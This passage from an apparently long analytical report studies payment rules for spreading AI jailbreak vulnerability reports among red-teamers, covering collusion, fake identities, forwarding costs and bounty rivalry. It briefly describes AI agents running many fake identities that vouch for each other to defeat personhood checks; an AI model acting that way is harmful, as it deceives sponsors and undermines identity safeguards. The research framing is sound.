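All of this requires a contribution that the sponsor can measure, which is easy for labelled pictures but much harder for vulnerability research. Chen and Li's lottery has a similar requirement. They describe it as safe against fake identities because participants have to prove that they are real contributors, for instance by supplying computing power or visiting a shop in person.

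### Agreements to stay silent

A can invent people without help, and A and B can cheat together by agreeing to tell nobody. In the example with a pool of 30, suppose that A and B each know one real newcomer, that A forwards first if both forward, and that C has nobody to tell.

| | B forwards | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A forwards | A 8.8, B 8.72 | A 10.8, B 8 |
| A stays silent | A 8, B 10.8 | A 10, B 10 |

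Whatever B does, A earns more by forwarding, and the same is true for B, so forwarding is a dominant strategy for both. But when both forward, they earn 8.8 and 8.72, whereas they would have earned 10 each if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. A dominant strategy protects the sponsor when people decide separately, but not when A and B can make a deal and trust each other to keep it.

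If A and B meet only once, each has a reason to break the deal, because doing so earns an extra 0.8. Red-teamers who work in the same small field will probably share many reports. Suppose that A and B agree to stay silent every time, and that if either of them ever forwards, both forward from then on. Let *p* be the probability that each report will be followed by another. A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

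10 ≥ 10.8 × (1 − *p*) + 8.8 × *p*

which is true whenever *p* is at least 0.4. For B the figure is slightly lower. In a community where the same people receive several reports a year, *p* is likely to be far above that.

The agreement also needs a way to detect breaches, and the payout rule provides one. If A secretly forwards the report, B's reward falls from 10 to 8, so B can tell from the payment. The sponsor could hide this by combining the rewards for several reports into one quarterly payment, but participants would then find it harder to check that they were paid correctly.

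A larger first layer has even more to gain from silence. If ten people share the 30, each gets 3, but if each tells one newcomer, their average reward falls to about 0.92. Ten people will find it harder than two to keep an agreement, particularly if they don't know one another, so the sponsor has a good reason to choose first contacts from separate social circles.

Letting forwarders keep more of the money they collect from colleagues helps a little. If they keep half instead of a fifth, A and B get 10 and 9.8 when both forward, so they have hardly any reason to agree on silence. At 60% they get 10.4 and 10.16, which is better than silence. But C still drops to 6.4. C could offer A and B 1 between them to keep quiet, and all three would be better off than if A and B forwarded.

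The underlying cause is the demand for a fully spent budget. If the rule always pays out the whole pool, a silent first layer receives all of it, and every unit that later reaches a newcomer comes out of the first layer's money. The two rules that leave some money unspent don't have this problem. Under the starter rule, the first layer shares $500 of a $1,000 pool whether everyone in it forwards or nobody does. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, persons 1, 2 and 3 would get 20 each by staying silent, which is less than any of them gets when all three invite people. A sponsor who fears agreed silence should therefore prefer a rule that can leave money over. (This holds only while forwarding is free, since a group that stays silent also saves itself the effort.)

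Chen and Li show that if any connected group of participants in their lottery departs from full forwarding, at least one member of the group loses by it. The result applies to networks in which the first people informed, and everyone after them, each have the same number of further contacts, at least three. A group is connected if its members are linked by invitations among themselves. The people the sponsor informs first are linked only through the sponsor, so the result doesn't cover an agreement between them. Chen and Li describe these people as being in a prisoner's dilemma, and rely on that dilemma to spread the information. Among red-teamers, the first people informed could easily be friends, who might agree to stay silent.

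The most recent work on colluding groups concerns diffusion auctions, in which a seller reaches buyers through other buyers. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier auction of this type was safe against collusion. In its example, two buyers value an item at 0.1 each, and both know a third who values it at 1. Under two standard rules, if both honestly invite the third, the third wins and pays 0.1, and the first two get nothing. If the first two collude and one stays out of the auction, they win the item for free.

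Zhang and colleagues fix this by changing what the first buyer pays. The extra charge depends only on bids from people who are connected to that buyer solely through the seller, and so can't collude with the buyer. This reduces the seller's revenue. If everyone is connected to everyone else, no such people exist, so the charge is zero and the seller earns nothing. Running an auction is different from circulating a report, but the difficulty probably carries over, because this protection needs outsiders and a small professional community may not have any.

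### Several people posing as one

Most research on referral payments uses "collusion" to mean several people posing as a single participant, rather than agreeing to stay silent. Zheng and colleagues leave collusion for future work, but their rule gives people a reason to collude in this way. In the example, persons 1 and 4 earn 26.5 between them. If person 4 doesn't register and person 1 hands in all 20 units of work, person 1 has a weight of 20/60 × 100, or 33.3, before any referral payments.

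Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, examine the two kinds of cheating together. In their model, someone sends out a question, people pass it on until it reaches a person who can answer, and the asker rewards only the people in the chain that led to the answer. They show that no rule can prevent fake identities, prevent several people from posing as one, and still pay everyone in the chain.

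The proof compares a chain of *n* people with one that is two people longer. Write *x*(*i*, *n*) for the reward of the *i*th person in a chain of *n*. If splitting into two identities never pays, applying the condition twice gives

*x*(*i*, *n*) ≥ *x*(*i*, *n*+2) + 2*x*(*i*+1, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+2, *n*+2)

If three people never gain by posing as one, then

*x*(*i*, *n*) ≤ *x*(*i*, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+1, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+2, *n*+2)

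Both can be true only if the middle person, *i*+1, gets nothing.

A rule from *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) shows what this means in money. With a prize of $900 and its setting at one third, it pays as follows:

| People in the chain | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | – | – | $900 |
| 2 | $300 | $600 | – | $900 |
| 3 | $100 | $200 | $400 | $700 |

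A lone answerer who poses as two people still gets $900, and one who poses as three gets only $700, so inventing extra people doesn't increase the payment. But three real people who pose as one get $900 to share instead of $700.

Tang and Zhang compare this rule with a collusion-proof one that always pays the whole prize but lets people gain by using fake identities. Under the second rule, with a $700 prize and the setting at one half, the answerer in a chain of two gets about $467 but can collect $600 by posing as two people.

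Tang and Zhang also design a compromise in which adding one fake identity always raises a person's reward. The gain is capped at twice the honest amount, and adding more fakes beyond a certain number reduces it. An earlier design, *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013), gives most of the money to the person with the answer and whoever referred them directly. The paper acknowledges that participants can gain by colluding.

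A sponsor can avoid the conflict by paying strictly in proportion to measured work. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) analyses how to reward the people whose computers maintain a blockchain. If rewards are proportional to computing power, nobody gains by splitting their power across several names or merging it with someone else's. Paying by the square root rewards splitting, since someone with four units counts as 2 under one name and as 4 under four names. Paying by the square rewards merging, since two people with one unit each count as 2 separately and as 4 together. But a strictly proportional rule leaves no room for a referral payment, so it gives nobody a reason to forward anything.

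If three red-teamers pose as one, the sponsor of vulnerability reports does not know that two other people have an unrepaired jailbreak. This may concern the sponsor more than the money.

### Checking who is real

The impossibility result no longer holds if the sponsor can confirm that every newcomer is a different real person. Health surveys that pay for referrals have tried to do this, and their experience gives some idea of how hard it is.

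*A Web-Based, Respondent-Driven Sampling Survey Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (Karuchit, Thiengtham and colleagues, 2024) describes an online survey in Thailand that paid $9.40 for a completed interview and $1.60 for each successful referral. As the main safeguard, each participant had to confirm a mobile phone number with a code, and each number could be used only once. One or more people got round this by renting other people's numbers online for $0.60 to $1.60 each. A fake recruit could therefore bring in up to $11 for at most $1.60. The organisers found 318 fraudulent enrolments, about 15% of the total, and couldn't tell how many people were responsible.

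Karuchit and colleagues discovered the fraud on day 33, and only because what seemed to be the same person kept phoning to ask about payments for different participants. They cancelled the referral coupons connected with the fakes and began to pay three days after an interview instead of three minutes. They saw no further signs of fraud. This is encouraging, but they noticed the first wave by luck, so a more careful fraudster might have gone unseen.

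Other surveys had similar trouble. *Identifying the Most Effective Recruitment Strategy Using Financial Reimbursements* mentions participants who created false email addresses to inflate their referral counts. In *Potential and Challenges in Collecting Social and Behavioral Data*, the organisers asked some suspicious participants for identity documents. Most of them didn't reply or couldn't supply any, and their Facebook accounts were often new and had no friends.

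A phone check costs a cheat even less than it appears to, because one number can often support several accounts, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization*. Using prices from 2013 and 2014, they calculate that a defender who assumes one number per account overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Raising the price of a single verification can make this worse, because honest people pay the increase while attackers buy in bulk. Maleki and colleagues recommend limiting how many accounts can share a number, which doesn't raise the cost for someone who needs only one account.

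Even a perfect one-number-per-person limit would be far too weak for the payments discussed here. Under the rule with moving balances, Ana's first forward would earn $30 for her and $120 for the newcomer. If she invented the newcomer, she would collect both payments, a total of $150, which is roughly a hundred times what the Thai fraudster paid for a phone number.

The sponsor could also look for fake identities in the pattern of links between participants. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) presents an auction in which inviting "suspicious" participants brings no benefit, though the paper acknowledges that this weakens the incentive to spread information. A second design in the paper restores much of that incentive for a small loss of revenue. Methods of this type usually assume that honest people have many links to one another and few to the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant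 reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat some of these methods. Most newcomers to a referral scheme are at the edge, and an honest newcomer whom only one person knows looks much like a fake.

The remaining option is a central authority that certifies identities. *Clear Human Web* (2026) summarises a classic result by John Douceur that Sybil attacks are always possible without one. An authority that issues one credential per person, for example by checking government identity numbers, can stop them easily. But everyone has to trust it, and many people don't want to hand over sensitive information. A red-teamer who works under a pseudonym might well refuse. *Clear Human Web* describes a partial solution called SyRA, which turns an official identity into a single pseudonym for each setting, so that a sponsor could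 count people without learning their names.

A sponsor of vulnerability reports is better placed for this than a national survey because it deals with far fewer people, pays them enough to justify some paperwork, and has other reasons to want to know who holds an unrepaired jailbreak. But a credential shows only that a person exists, and the phone owners in Thailand were real people too. Ana could sign up a cousin who has no interest in AI security and split the $120 with him, and every identity check would pass. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about World ID, which uses a biometric scan to tie one credential to one human body. Its protection holds only if people can't resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it.

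The sponsor might then ask newcomers to prove that they are working red-teamers, perhaps by reproducing the jailbreak or writing a short assessment of it. A few years ago this would have kept out most relatives posing as red-teamers. An AI agent can now probably do either task for them, and can run a hundred fake colleagues at once. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proofs of personhood don't work for AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent for almost nothing, and it lists agent identities that are hard to fake as an open problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can register many identities that vouch for each other until they look like a well-reviewed business partner. It recommends one root credential per human and a visible link from every agent to the person behind it.

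AI agents also weaken the defence based on measured work. Zheng and colleagues assume that inventing identities doesn't let a person do more work. If each invented colleague is an AI agent that does real work, the operator's total rises with each one, and the majority assumption soon fails. This may not matter to a sponsor who wants only the work, but a sponsor who wants a report to reach more people would be paying for copies of one person.

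## When forwarding costs time or money

Passing on a report takes work, even when the sponsor has confirmed that every participant is a real person and that nobody has agreed to stay silent. Shi and colleagues leave this work out of their model.

### What a forward costs

A careful red-teamer would remove harmful material from a jailbreak report before passing it to another company, try the jailbreak on that company's model and fill in its form. The forms are the best documented part of this work. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. One of OpenAI's forms has the fewest required fields, with 4, and the form from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has the most, with up to 20. The longest form, from MITRE ATLAS, has 53 fields in total. Filling in only the required fields on all 12 would take at least 107 answers. The systems also sort flaws into different categories,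 so a red-teamer can't simply copy answers from one form to the next.

If notifying a dozen organisations takes an eight-hour day, the low end of the estimate by Zhu and colleagues, each forward takes 40 minutes and costs $50 at an assumed $75 an hour. This covers only filling in the forms. Testing the jailbreak on another model costs extra, and the sender may also risk losing a bounty or breaching a secrecy agreement. Telling a trusted colleague is probably much cheaper, since it may take only a message.

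A shared form would remove much of this work. FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their comparison, has six required fields and produces one report for many recipients. In July 2026 it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. An AI agent could probably fill in the separate forms as well. Either way, the red-teamer would do most of the work once per report instead of once per recipient.

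### How many forwards a pool can pay for

Let each forward cost *c*. For someone with *n* contacts, telling all of them is at least as good as telling none only if

reward for telling all − *c* × *n* ≥ reward for telling none

No reward is below zero, so the reward for telling everyone must be at least *c* × *n*. Now add this up over all the participants. Their rewards come to at most *B*, and their contacts add up to the total number of forwards, so

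*c* × number of forwards ≤ *B*

A pool of $10,000 can pay for at most 200 forwards at $50 each. That is enough to send each of 16 reports to a dozen organisations.

This limit follows from the model's definitions but is not a published theorem. It assumes that every forward costs the same, that everyone tells all their contacts, and that participants care only about money and get it only from the pool. If costs differ, the limit applies to their sum. The limit is also much looser if most of the work is done only once, however many people receive the report. Suppose a red-teamer spends $40 preparing a report and $1 on each recipient. Telling 12 people then costs $52 instead of $600, and the same pool could pay 192 red-teamers to make 2,304 forwards.

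Any positive forwarding cost *c*, however small, breaks the general guarantee that Shi and colleagues prove. For any pool *B*, some network needs more than *B*/*c* forwards, and no budget-feasible rule can cover everyone's costs in that network. The guarantee can therefore hold only in networks below a certain size. Diffusion auctions have a similar weakness. *Incentivize Diffusion with Fair Rewards* (2019) proves that a seller earns more when buyers invite other buyers, but acknowledges in a footnote that this no longer holds if spreading the news has a cost.

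### Why a large enough pool can still fail

Payments must depend on forwarding as well as stay within the limit. Under the rule with moving balances, a $1,000 pool with four people in the first layer gives Ana $250 just for having heard the report. Her first forward adds only $30. If forwarding costs her $50, she will keep quiet, even though the pool could in principle pay for 20 forwards at that cost.

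Another problem with the starter rule is that its layers run out of money as the network grows. In one example, the pool is $10,000, β = ½ and *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1. The sponsor tells four people, and everyone who hears the report knows three others who haven't.

| Layer | People | Layer's share | Forwards if everyone tells three | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $5,000 | 12 | $600 |
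| 2 | 12 | $2,500 | 36 | $1,800 |
| 3 | 36 | $1,250 | 108 | $5,400 |
| 4 | 108 | $625 | 324 | $16,200 |
| 5 | 324 | $312.50 | 972 | $48,600 |
| 6 | 972 | $156.25 | 2,916 | $145,800 |

The sixth layer shares about $156 in total, or 16 cents per person. That total would cover three forwards, but the report would never reach the sixth layer.

The rule pays people in the first layer much more than it needs to. If everyone in that layer tells three people, each person earns $250 from their third forward.

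The second layer is a borderline case. Suppose Ben is one of its 12 members and his 11 colleagues each tell three people. His first forward earns about $53, his second $51 and his third $49. Telling all three contacts earns $153 and costs $150, so it beats telling none, but he does better by telling only two because the third forward earns less than it costs. If his colleagues told only two people each, his third forward would earn $62 and would be worth making. His best choice depends on what the others do, so telling every contact is no longer a dominant strategy.

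In the third layer, nobody can earn more than $33 from a forward, even if everyone else in the layer stays silent. The report stops there, after reaching at most 52 people. The sponsor has paid $8,750 for at most 48 forwards, which cost the participants $2,400. It paid this much because this version of the rule also rewards people who tell nobody.

Changing β helps only a little, because the sixth layer's share peaks at about $670, when β is 5/6. If each person tells *r* new people, the money available per forward is multiplied by β/*r* from one layer to the next. In this example that factor is one sixth, so the amount falls from $417 to $69 to $12. Since β is below 1, the amount shrinks even when each person tells only one other. A sponsor whose participants have real costs should therefore tell as many people as possible directly and rely on only one or two further layers.

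### Telling every contact and reaching every person

The proofs are about getting people to tell all their contacts, but a sponsor who wants everyone to hear a report needs far fewer forwards. Suppose the sponsor tells A, B and C, who all know D, E, F and G, and these four all know H and I.

| | Forwards that reach everyone once | Forwards if everyone tells every contact |
|---|---|---|
| To D, E, F and G | 4 | 12 |
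| To H and I | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 20 |
| Cost at $50 each | $300 | $1,000 |

The gap is wider in close-knit groups. Twenty people who all know one another form 190 pairs, but once one of them has the report, 19 forwards are enough to inform the rest. Red-teamers who specialise in the same kind of attack may well form such a group. Some duplication is useful because a contact may ignore the first message, but people hardly need ten copies each.

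Paying only for the first copy of a report to arrive doesn't save the sponsor money. If three red-teamers each put $50 of effort into a report for the same contact, and each has a one-in-three chance of being first, the payment must be at least $150 to make the effort worthwhile, which is as much as paying all three $50. It would be cheaper to let red-teamers reserve a contact before they start work, with a deadline so that nobody can block a contact indefinitely. The sponsor would have to keep the list of reservations private, because it would show who holds an unrepaired jailbreak.

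### Asking people what forwarding would cost them

So far every forward has cost $50, but in practice costs vary and only the red-teamers know their own. The sponsor could ask for quotes and hire whoever quotes the least, but if it pays people what they quote, they have a reason to exaggerate. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) shows how to get honest quotes without going over a fixed budget.

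The textbook solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, makes honesty the best choice but can far exceed the budget. In Singer's example, one seller's cost equals the whole budget, while all the others have small costs. VCG buys from all the low-cost sellers and pays each of them the entire budget, which comes to $19,000 with 20 sellers and a budget of $1,000.

If everyone is equally valuable to the sponsor, Singer's own rule is simple:

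1. Sort the quotes from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest number *k* for which the *k*th quote is no more than *B*/*k*.
3. Hire the *k* cheapest people and pay each of them either *B*/*k* or the next quote after theirs, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the sponsor has $1,000, and six red-teamers quote $60, $90, $120, $220, $240 and $270 for briefing the same number of contacts. The fourth quote, $220, is below $1,000/4 = $250, but the fifth, $240, is above $1,000/5 = $200, so the sponsor hires four people. The sponsor pays each of them the fifth quote, $240, because it is less than $250, for a total of $960.

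The four people's costs total only $490. The sponsor pays the extra $470 to keep their quotes honest. Because their pay doesn't depend on their own quotes, they gain nothing by inflating them. The "next quote" part of the rule is also necessary. If the sponsor simply paid $250 each, the person with a cost of $240 could quote $210, push out the person who quoted $220 and make a profit of $10. Under Singer's rule, the same person would receive only $220 and lose $20.

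A sponsor who knew everyone's true costs could have hired all six for exactly $1,000. Singer proves that the rule always hires at least half as many people as such a sponsor could, and that no rule that gives people reason to report their costs honestly can guarantee more.

Setting payments is harder when contacts overlap. If Ana and Ben know the same five people, hiring Ben as well as Ana reaches no one new. Economists call this a coverage problem, because the sponsor wants to cover as many different people as possible. Ben's value depends on whether the sponsor counts Ana first, which depends on their quotes. People can therefore influence their own pay through their quotes, so the simple rule no longer ensures honest quotes.

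More elaborate rules do, but their guarantees are weaker. *Coverage, Matching, and Beyond* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) reports that a later rule of Singer's for this problem guarantees only 1/31 of the coverage possible with full knowledge of costs, and presents a new rule that guarantees 1/15. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) lists a rule that guarantees about 22% for a broader class of problems. These are worst-case figures, and a sponsor would normally do better. *How to win Friends and Influence People, Truthfully* (Singer, 2011) reports that its mechanisms for buying influence worked well in experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

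Researchers still use this problem to test new rules. In *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026), an advertiser pays selected users to spread information to their neighbours, and each user has a private cost. The experiments use three real networks, the largest with 265,214 members. Unlike Singer's buyer, the advertiser subtracts the users' costs from the number of people reached, so it would not select a user whose time costs $200 to inform one more person.

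Such a rule avoids paying for duplicates and accounts for costs, which Shi and colleagues' rules don't. But the sponsor must know in advance who the red-teamers are and whom they know, and a sponsor with that much information could often contact everyone directly. The rule also covers only one step, because the people Ana briefs aren't paid for briefing others.

Liu and colleagues come closer to combining private costs with a spreading network. In their example, a buyer with a budget of 32 knows that there are at most 16 sellers, whose items are equally valuable. The buyer divides the budget into four parts of 8 and works outwards through the network. It finds one seller who will accept 8, then two who will accept 4 each, then four who will accept 2 each. It can't find eight who will accept 1 each, so it buys seven items for 24.

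In this model, a seller's private cost is the cost of supplying an item, and invitations are free. Sellers can't lose by inviting others, because newcomers are further from the buyer and come later in the queue, but they gain only if the newcomers are needed to complete a group. If each invitation cost $50, many sellers would be better off sending none.

### Paying people who know how many contacts they can reach

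Neoh and colleagues study another kind of private information, the number of contacts each participant is likely to bring in. Their HIV-testing programme has one budget for reward money and another for vouchers, each of which allows one referral. Vouchers would suit vulnerability reports quite well, because if each one gave permission to tell one person, the voucher budget would cap the number of people authorised to receive an unrepaired jailbreak.

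Paying per referral encourages people to ask for too many vouchers, while paying only those who use all their vouchers encourages them to ask for too few. Suppose the second scheme pays one unit per voucher, and someone has a 20% chance of recruiting five contacts and an 80% chance of recruiting six. Asking for five vouchers guarantees 5 units, while asking for six earns 4.8 on average, so this person asks for five even though they would probably have used a sixth.

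Neoh and colleagues propose two kinds of contract that avoid these extremes. The voucher-price contract pays one unit per referral and a smaller amount for each voucher the participant declines. Suppose participants can take up to ten vouchers and earn 0.25 units for each one they decline. Someone with a 90% chance of recruiting two contacts and a 10% chance of recruiting eight expects 4 units from taking two vouchers and 3.1 from taking eight. At that rate, people take an extra voucher only if they have at least a 25% chance of using it. The drawback is that the programme has to set aside money for declined vouchers.

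The completion-bonus contract pays part of the reward per referral and the rest only if the participant uses every voucher. With 0.4 units per referral and a bonus of 0.6 per voucher, the person in the last example still asks for two vouchers. The person who will recruit five or six contacts now asks for six, which raises the expected reward from 5 units to 5.2. This contract never requires reserving more than one unit per voucher.

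Neoh and colleagues judge these contracts against an imaginary programme that knows everyone's prospects. Let *m* be the largest number of contacts anyone can recruit. If the reward budget is no larger than the voucher budget, no fixed menu of contracts can guarantee more than O(1/√*m*) of that programme's result, a fraction that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*m* as *m* grows. For *m* = 100 and 10,000 units in each budget, their formula caps the fraction at about 25% for some populations.

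Referral rewards work badly when a few people always recruit *m* contacts, more people recruit either *m* or nobody, and many never recruit anyone. Any reward that attracts the reliable recruiters also attracts the unreliable ones, who waste most of their vouchers. Red-teaming could resemble this if some people's contacts all belong to one private group, which may or may not let them share the report.

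The programme can get around this result in two ways. The first is to add reward money. With enough of it, the voucher-price contract does almost as well as the imaginary programme when budgets are large. A reward budget *m* times the voucher budget is always enough, and often much less is needed. The second way works if the programme knows that people's prospects are fairly regular ("log-concave" in the paper), as when someone expects to recruit between three and five contacts. The completion bonus then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the ideal when budgets are large, and no fixed menu can guarantee more.

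In simulations based on data about HIV transmission networks, both contracts did much better than these guarantees. There were 1,000 participants and 5,000 vouchers. Giving everyone five vouchers achieved 80% of the ideal, and the completion bonus achieved 95%. With equal budgets, the voucher-price contract achieved 56%, but this rose to 87% when the maximum was cut from 20 vouchers to 8. With a 50% larger budget and a maximum of 14, it reached 99%. The completion bonus was less robust, and fell to 39% when Neoh and colleagues made the participants much more all-or-nothing.

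However, these contracts don't pay people for effort. Each participant's number of possible referrals is fixed, and the reward only affects how many vouchers they request. Where forwarding takes work, the completion bonus could pay people less than their work is worth. If a unit is worth $50 and a red-teamer with six vouchers reaches five people, the payment is 2 units, or $100, for $250 of work. A sponsor would have to set the unit well above *c*, or pay mostly per referral and accept that people will request too many vouchers.

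### What paid referrals have achieved

Field experiments can show whether people respond to such payments. Shi and colleagues mention one by Naroditskiy and others that compared several rewards for spreading a charitable appeal on social media, where forwarding takes little more than a click. Passing on HIV self-tests takes more work. *Monetary incentives and peer referral in promoting secondary distribution of HIV self-testing* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this with 309 men who have sex with men in China.

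All participants could order up to five test kits and pass them on. One group got no payment for this. Members of a second group earned about $3 for each contact who uploaded a verified result, and the contact got $3 too. A third group got the same payments, plus a personal link that up to five more contacts could use to order their own kits.

| | No payment | Payment | Payment and link |
|---|---|---|---|
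| Participants | 102 | 103 | 104 |
| Contacts tested | 58 | 101 | 185 |
| Average per participant | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Participants who recruited anyone | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Contacts tested for the first time | 16 | 42 | 59 |
| Contacts who tested positive for HIV | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The small payment raised the average number of contacts by about 70%. Zhou and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusts for age, income and other differences and allows for people who would never recruit anyone. It gave a larger effect, about three times as many contacts (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9).

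Making referrals easier seems to have helped at least as much. With the link, participants no longer had to order a kit and hand it over. The group with the link recruited 84 more contacts than the group with payment alone, and 75 people came through the link. This evidence is weaker, though, because the link also doubled the number of contacts each participant could earn money for, and the adjusted difference between the two paid groups was not statistically significant. No group had the link without the payment, so the trial can't show what easier referral would have done alone. For vulnerability reports, it still suggests spending some of the money on a shared form before raising the reward per forward.

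Participants in the unpaid group recruited 58 contacts, so they evidently cared about something besides money, which casts doubt on one assumption behind the cost limit. If red-teamers also value getting a flaw fixed, the sponsor can pay them less than *c* per forward, and the pool will cover more than *B*/*c* forwards. But the sponsor also pays for forwards that would have happened anyway. In the trial, each additional contact tested cost the programme $14.90, about five times the $3 reward, although this figure also includes kits and staff. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that payment could weaken people's wish to help others, but recruitment rose in both paid groups.

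Referrals increased, but HIV diagnoses did not. The numbers are too small to show that payment made diagnosis less likely. Participants earned the same amount for any contact who took a test. Similarly, a sponsor who pays for every forward could get a report to many more people without reaching any more who can repair the flaw.

The trial differs from Shi and colleagues' model in two ways. It paid for only one step, so it can't show whether rewards would get a message passed through several layers. It also paid a fixed fee per referral, capped per person, so participants always knew what a referral would earn and didn't have to compete for a shared pool.

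Even a small upfront cost may have put people off. Participants had to pay a refundable deposit of $15 per kit, and 89 of the 417 men whom Zhou and colleagues assessed consented but never paid it, for reasons the researchers don't know. A red-teamer who has to do 40 minutes of unpaid work before learning what the forward will earn faces a bigger hurdle.

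## When telling a colleague creates a rival for the bounty

Unlike someone who passes on an advert, a finder who passes on a vulnerability report can lose the bounty when the recipient acts on it, because the recipient may submit it first. Even if the finder has already submitted the report to one developer, the recipient can adapt it to another company's model and collect a bounty there.

These bounties can be large. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten test questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a set of five questions, and OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000.

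Suppose a finder could collect $25,000 by submitting a jailbreak today but tells a colleague first, and there is a 2% chance that the colleague takes the bounty. The forward then costs the finder 0.02 × $25,000 = $500 on average. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. But the average loss is high even if colleagues are nearly always honest. Ana's first forward earned her $30 under the rule with moving balances, which would cover the risk only if fewer than about one colleague in 830 took the bounty. If each forward requires $50 of work and carries $500 of risk, a $10,000 pool could cover 18 forwards, compared with 200 if it had to cover only the work.

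The threat to the bounty also undermines the proof that forwarding is always worthwhile. In Shi and colleagues' model, what newcomers do later can't reduce Ana's reward. Suppose Ana finds a vulnerability and tells three colleagues, who each tell three more people. If each of these twelve people has a 2% chance of taking the bounty, her chance of losing it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Her expected loss is about $5,400, and most of that comes from the nine people she didn't tell herself. A rule that pays more for early forwards makes this worse, because it encourages her to tell people before her report is ready to submit.

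### A race among everyone who knows

*On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) presents the closest formal model. When someone makes a payment in Bitcoin, a digital currency, computers across a network compete to authorise it by solving a puzzle, and the owner of the first computer to succeed collects a fee. Only people who have heard about the payment can compete, so anyone who tells others reduces their own chance of collecting the fee.

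In the model, the sender tells a few people, called seeds, about the payment. Each seed is at the top of a tree in which everyone can tell *d* others. People decide whom to tell and how many fake identities to insert between themselves and each contact. Then everyone who knows about the payment competes for it, and each of these *k* people wins with probability 1/*k*. Fake identities add no computing power, so they don't improve anyone's chance of winning, but they can collect money meant for people who passed the news on.

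Babaioff and colleagues propose an "almost uniform" scheme, which pays everyone on the chain from the seed to the winner. Count the basic prize as 1, and let β be the payment for passing the news on and *M* the longest chain that earns anything. If the chain contains *h* identities, then

winner's reward = 1 + β × (*M* − *h* + 1)

and every other identity on the chain gets β. With a prize of $1,000, β = 0.1 and *M* = 5, suppose that Ana tells Ben, Ben tells Chloe, and Chloe wins. Chloe gets $1,300 and the other two get $100 each. The total is always $1,500, however long the chain is.

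Chloe gains nothing by adding fake identities when she claims the prize, because her reward already includes the $200 that two fakes would have brought her. Ana can gain by inserting a fake identity before telling her contacts, because she then gets $200 instead of $100 whenever someone below her wins. But the fake uses up a place in the chain, so the news stops one level sooner. If everyone can tell three others, Ana has 120 people below her without a fake and only 39 with one.

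Which effect is larger depends on how many other people are competing. Suppose there are 33 seeds, including Ana, and everyone below her forwards honestly. Her average earnings are then as follows:

| | The other 32 seeds tell nobody | The other 32 trees forward fully |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells nobody | $45.45 | $0.39 |
| Ana tells everyone and adds one fake identity | $129.17 | $2.38 |
| Ana tells everyone and adds no fakes | $88.24 | $3.38 |

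Honest forwarding is therefore not a dominant strategy, since Ana does better with a fake identity if the other seeds keep quiet. Babaioff and colleagues use a weaker concept, the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each person rules out any choice that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse, assumes that the others have done the same, and repeats the process with the choices that remain.

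In this scheme, people first rule out staying silent. Once they expect everyone to forward at least a little, they face more competition, and inserting the largest numbers of fake identities is no longer worthwhile. Ruling that out spreads the news further and increases competition again, until the only choice left is to forward honestly to everyone. Babaioff and colleagues prove that honest forwarding survives every order of elimination, and that it is the only choice that survives one particular order. The proof needs *d* to be at least 3, at least seven seeds, and at least 2/β + 6 other informed people. With β = 0.1, this makes 33 seeds.

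So participants have to trust one another's reasoning through several rounds, whereas a dominant strategy works whatever other people do. A group of red-teamers might manage this, but a newcomer who expects colleagues to keep quiet has good reason to keep quiet or cheat too.

The scheme can also be expensive. Setting β at 1 requires only 15 seeds but costs *M* + 1 times the basic prize. Setting it at 1/*M* costs twice the prize but requires 2*M* + 13 seeds. Babaioff and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid that needs 15 seeds, costs at most three times the prize on average, and guarantees that the news reaches just over half the network. For a $25,000 bounty, a sponsor using the hybrid might have to spend another $50,000 on forwarding.

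### Why a stronger guarantee is impossible

Babaioff and colleagues also prove that, in trees at least three levels deep, no reward scheme can make it a dominant strategy for everyone in the first three levels to forward and not invent identities. The proof depends on *m*, the payment to the middle identity in a chain of three.

Suppose that Ben has heard from Ana, and that his *d* contacts will tell nobody. Let *w* be his reward if he wins himself, and let *k* again be the number of competitors if he stays silent. Forwarding is at least as good as silence only if

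(*w* + *d* × *m*) / (*k* + *d*) ≥ *w*/*k*

which means that *m* must be at least *w*/*k*, and so greater than zero.

Suppose that Ana's contacts tell nobody, but always make a winning chain look three identities long. If Ana adds no fake, a winning contact adds one and takes the middle payment. If Ana adds a fake, the contact doesn't, and Ana gets the middle payment as well as her own. The number of competitors is the same in both cases, so honesty is her best choice only if *m* is zero or less, which contradicts the first result.

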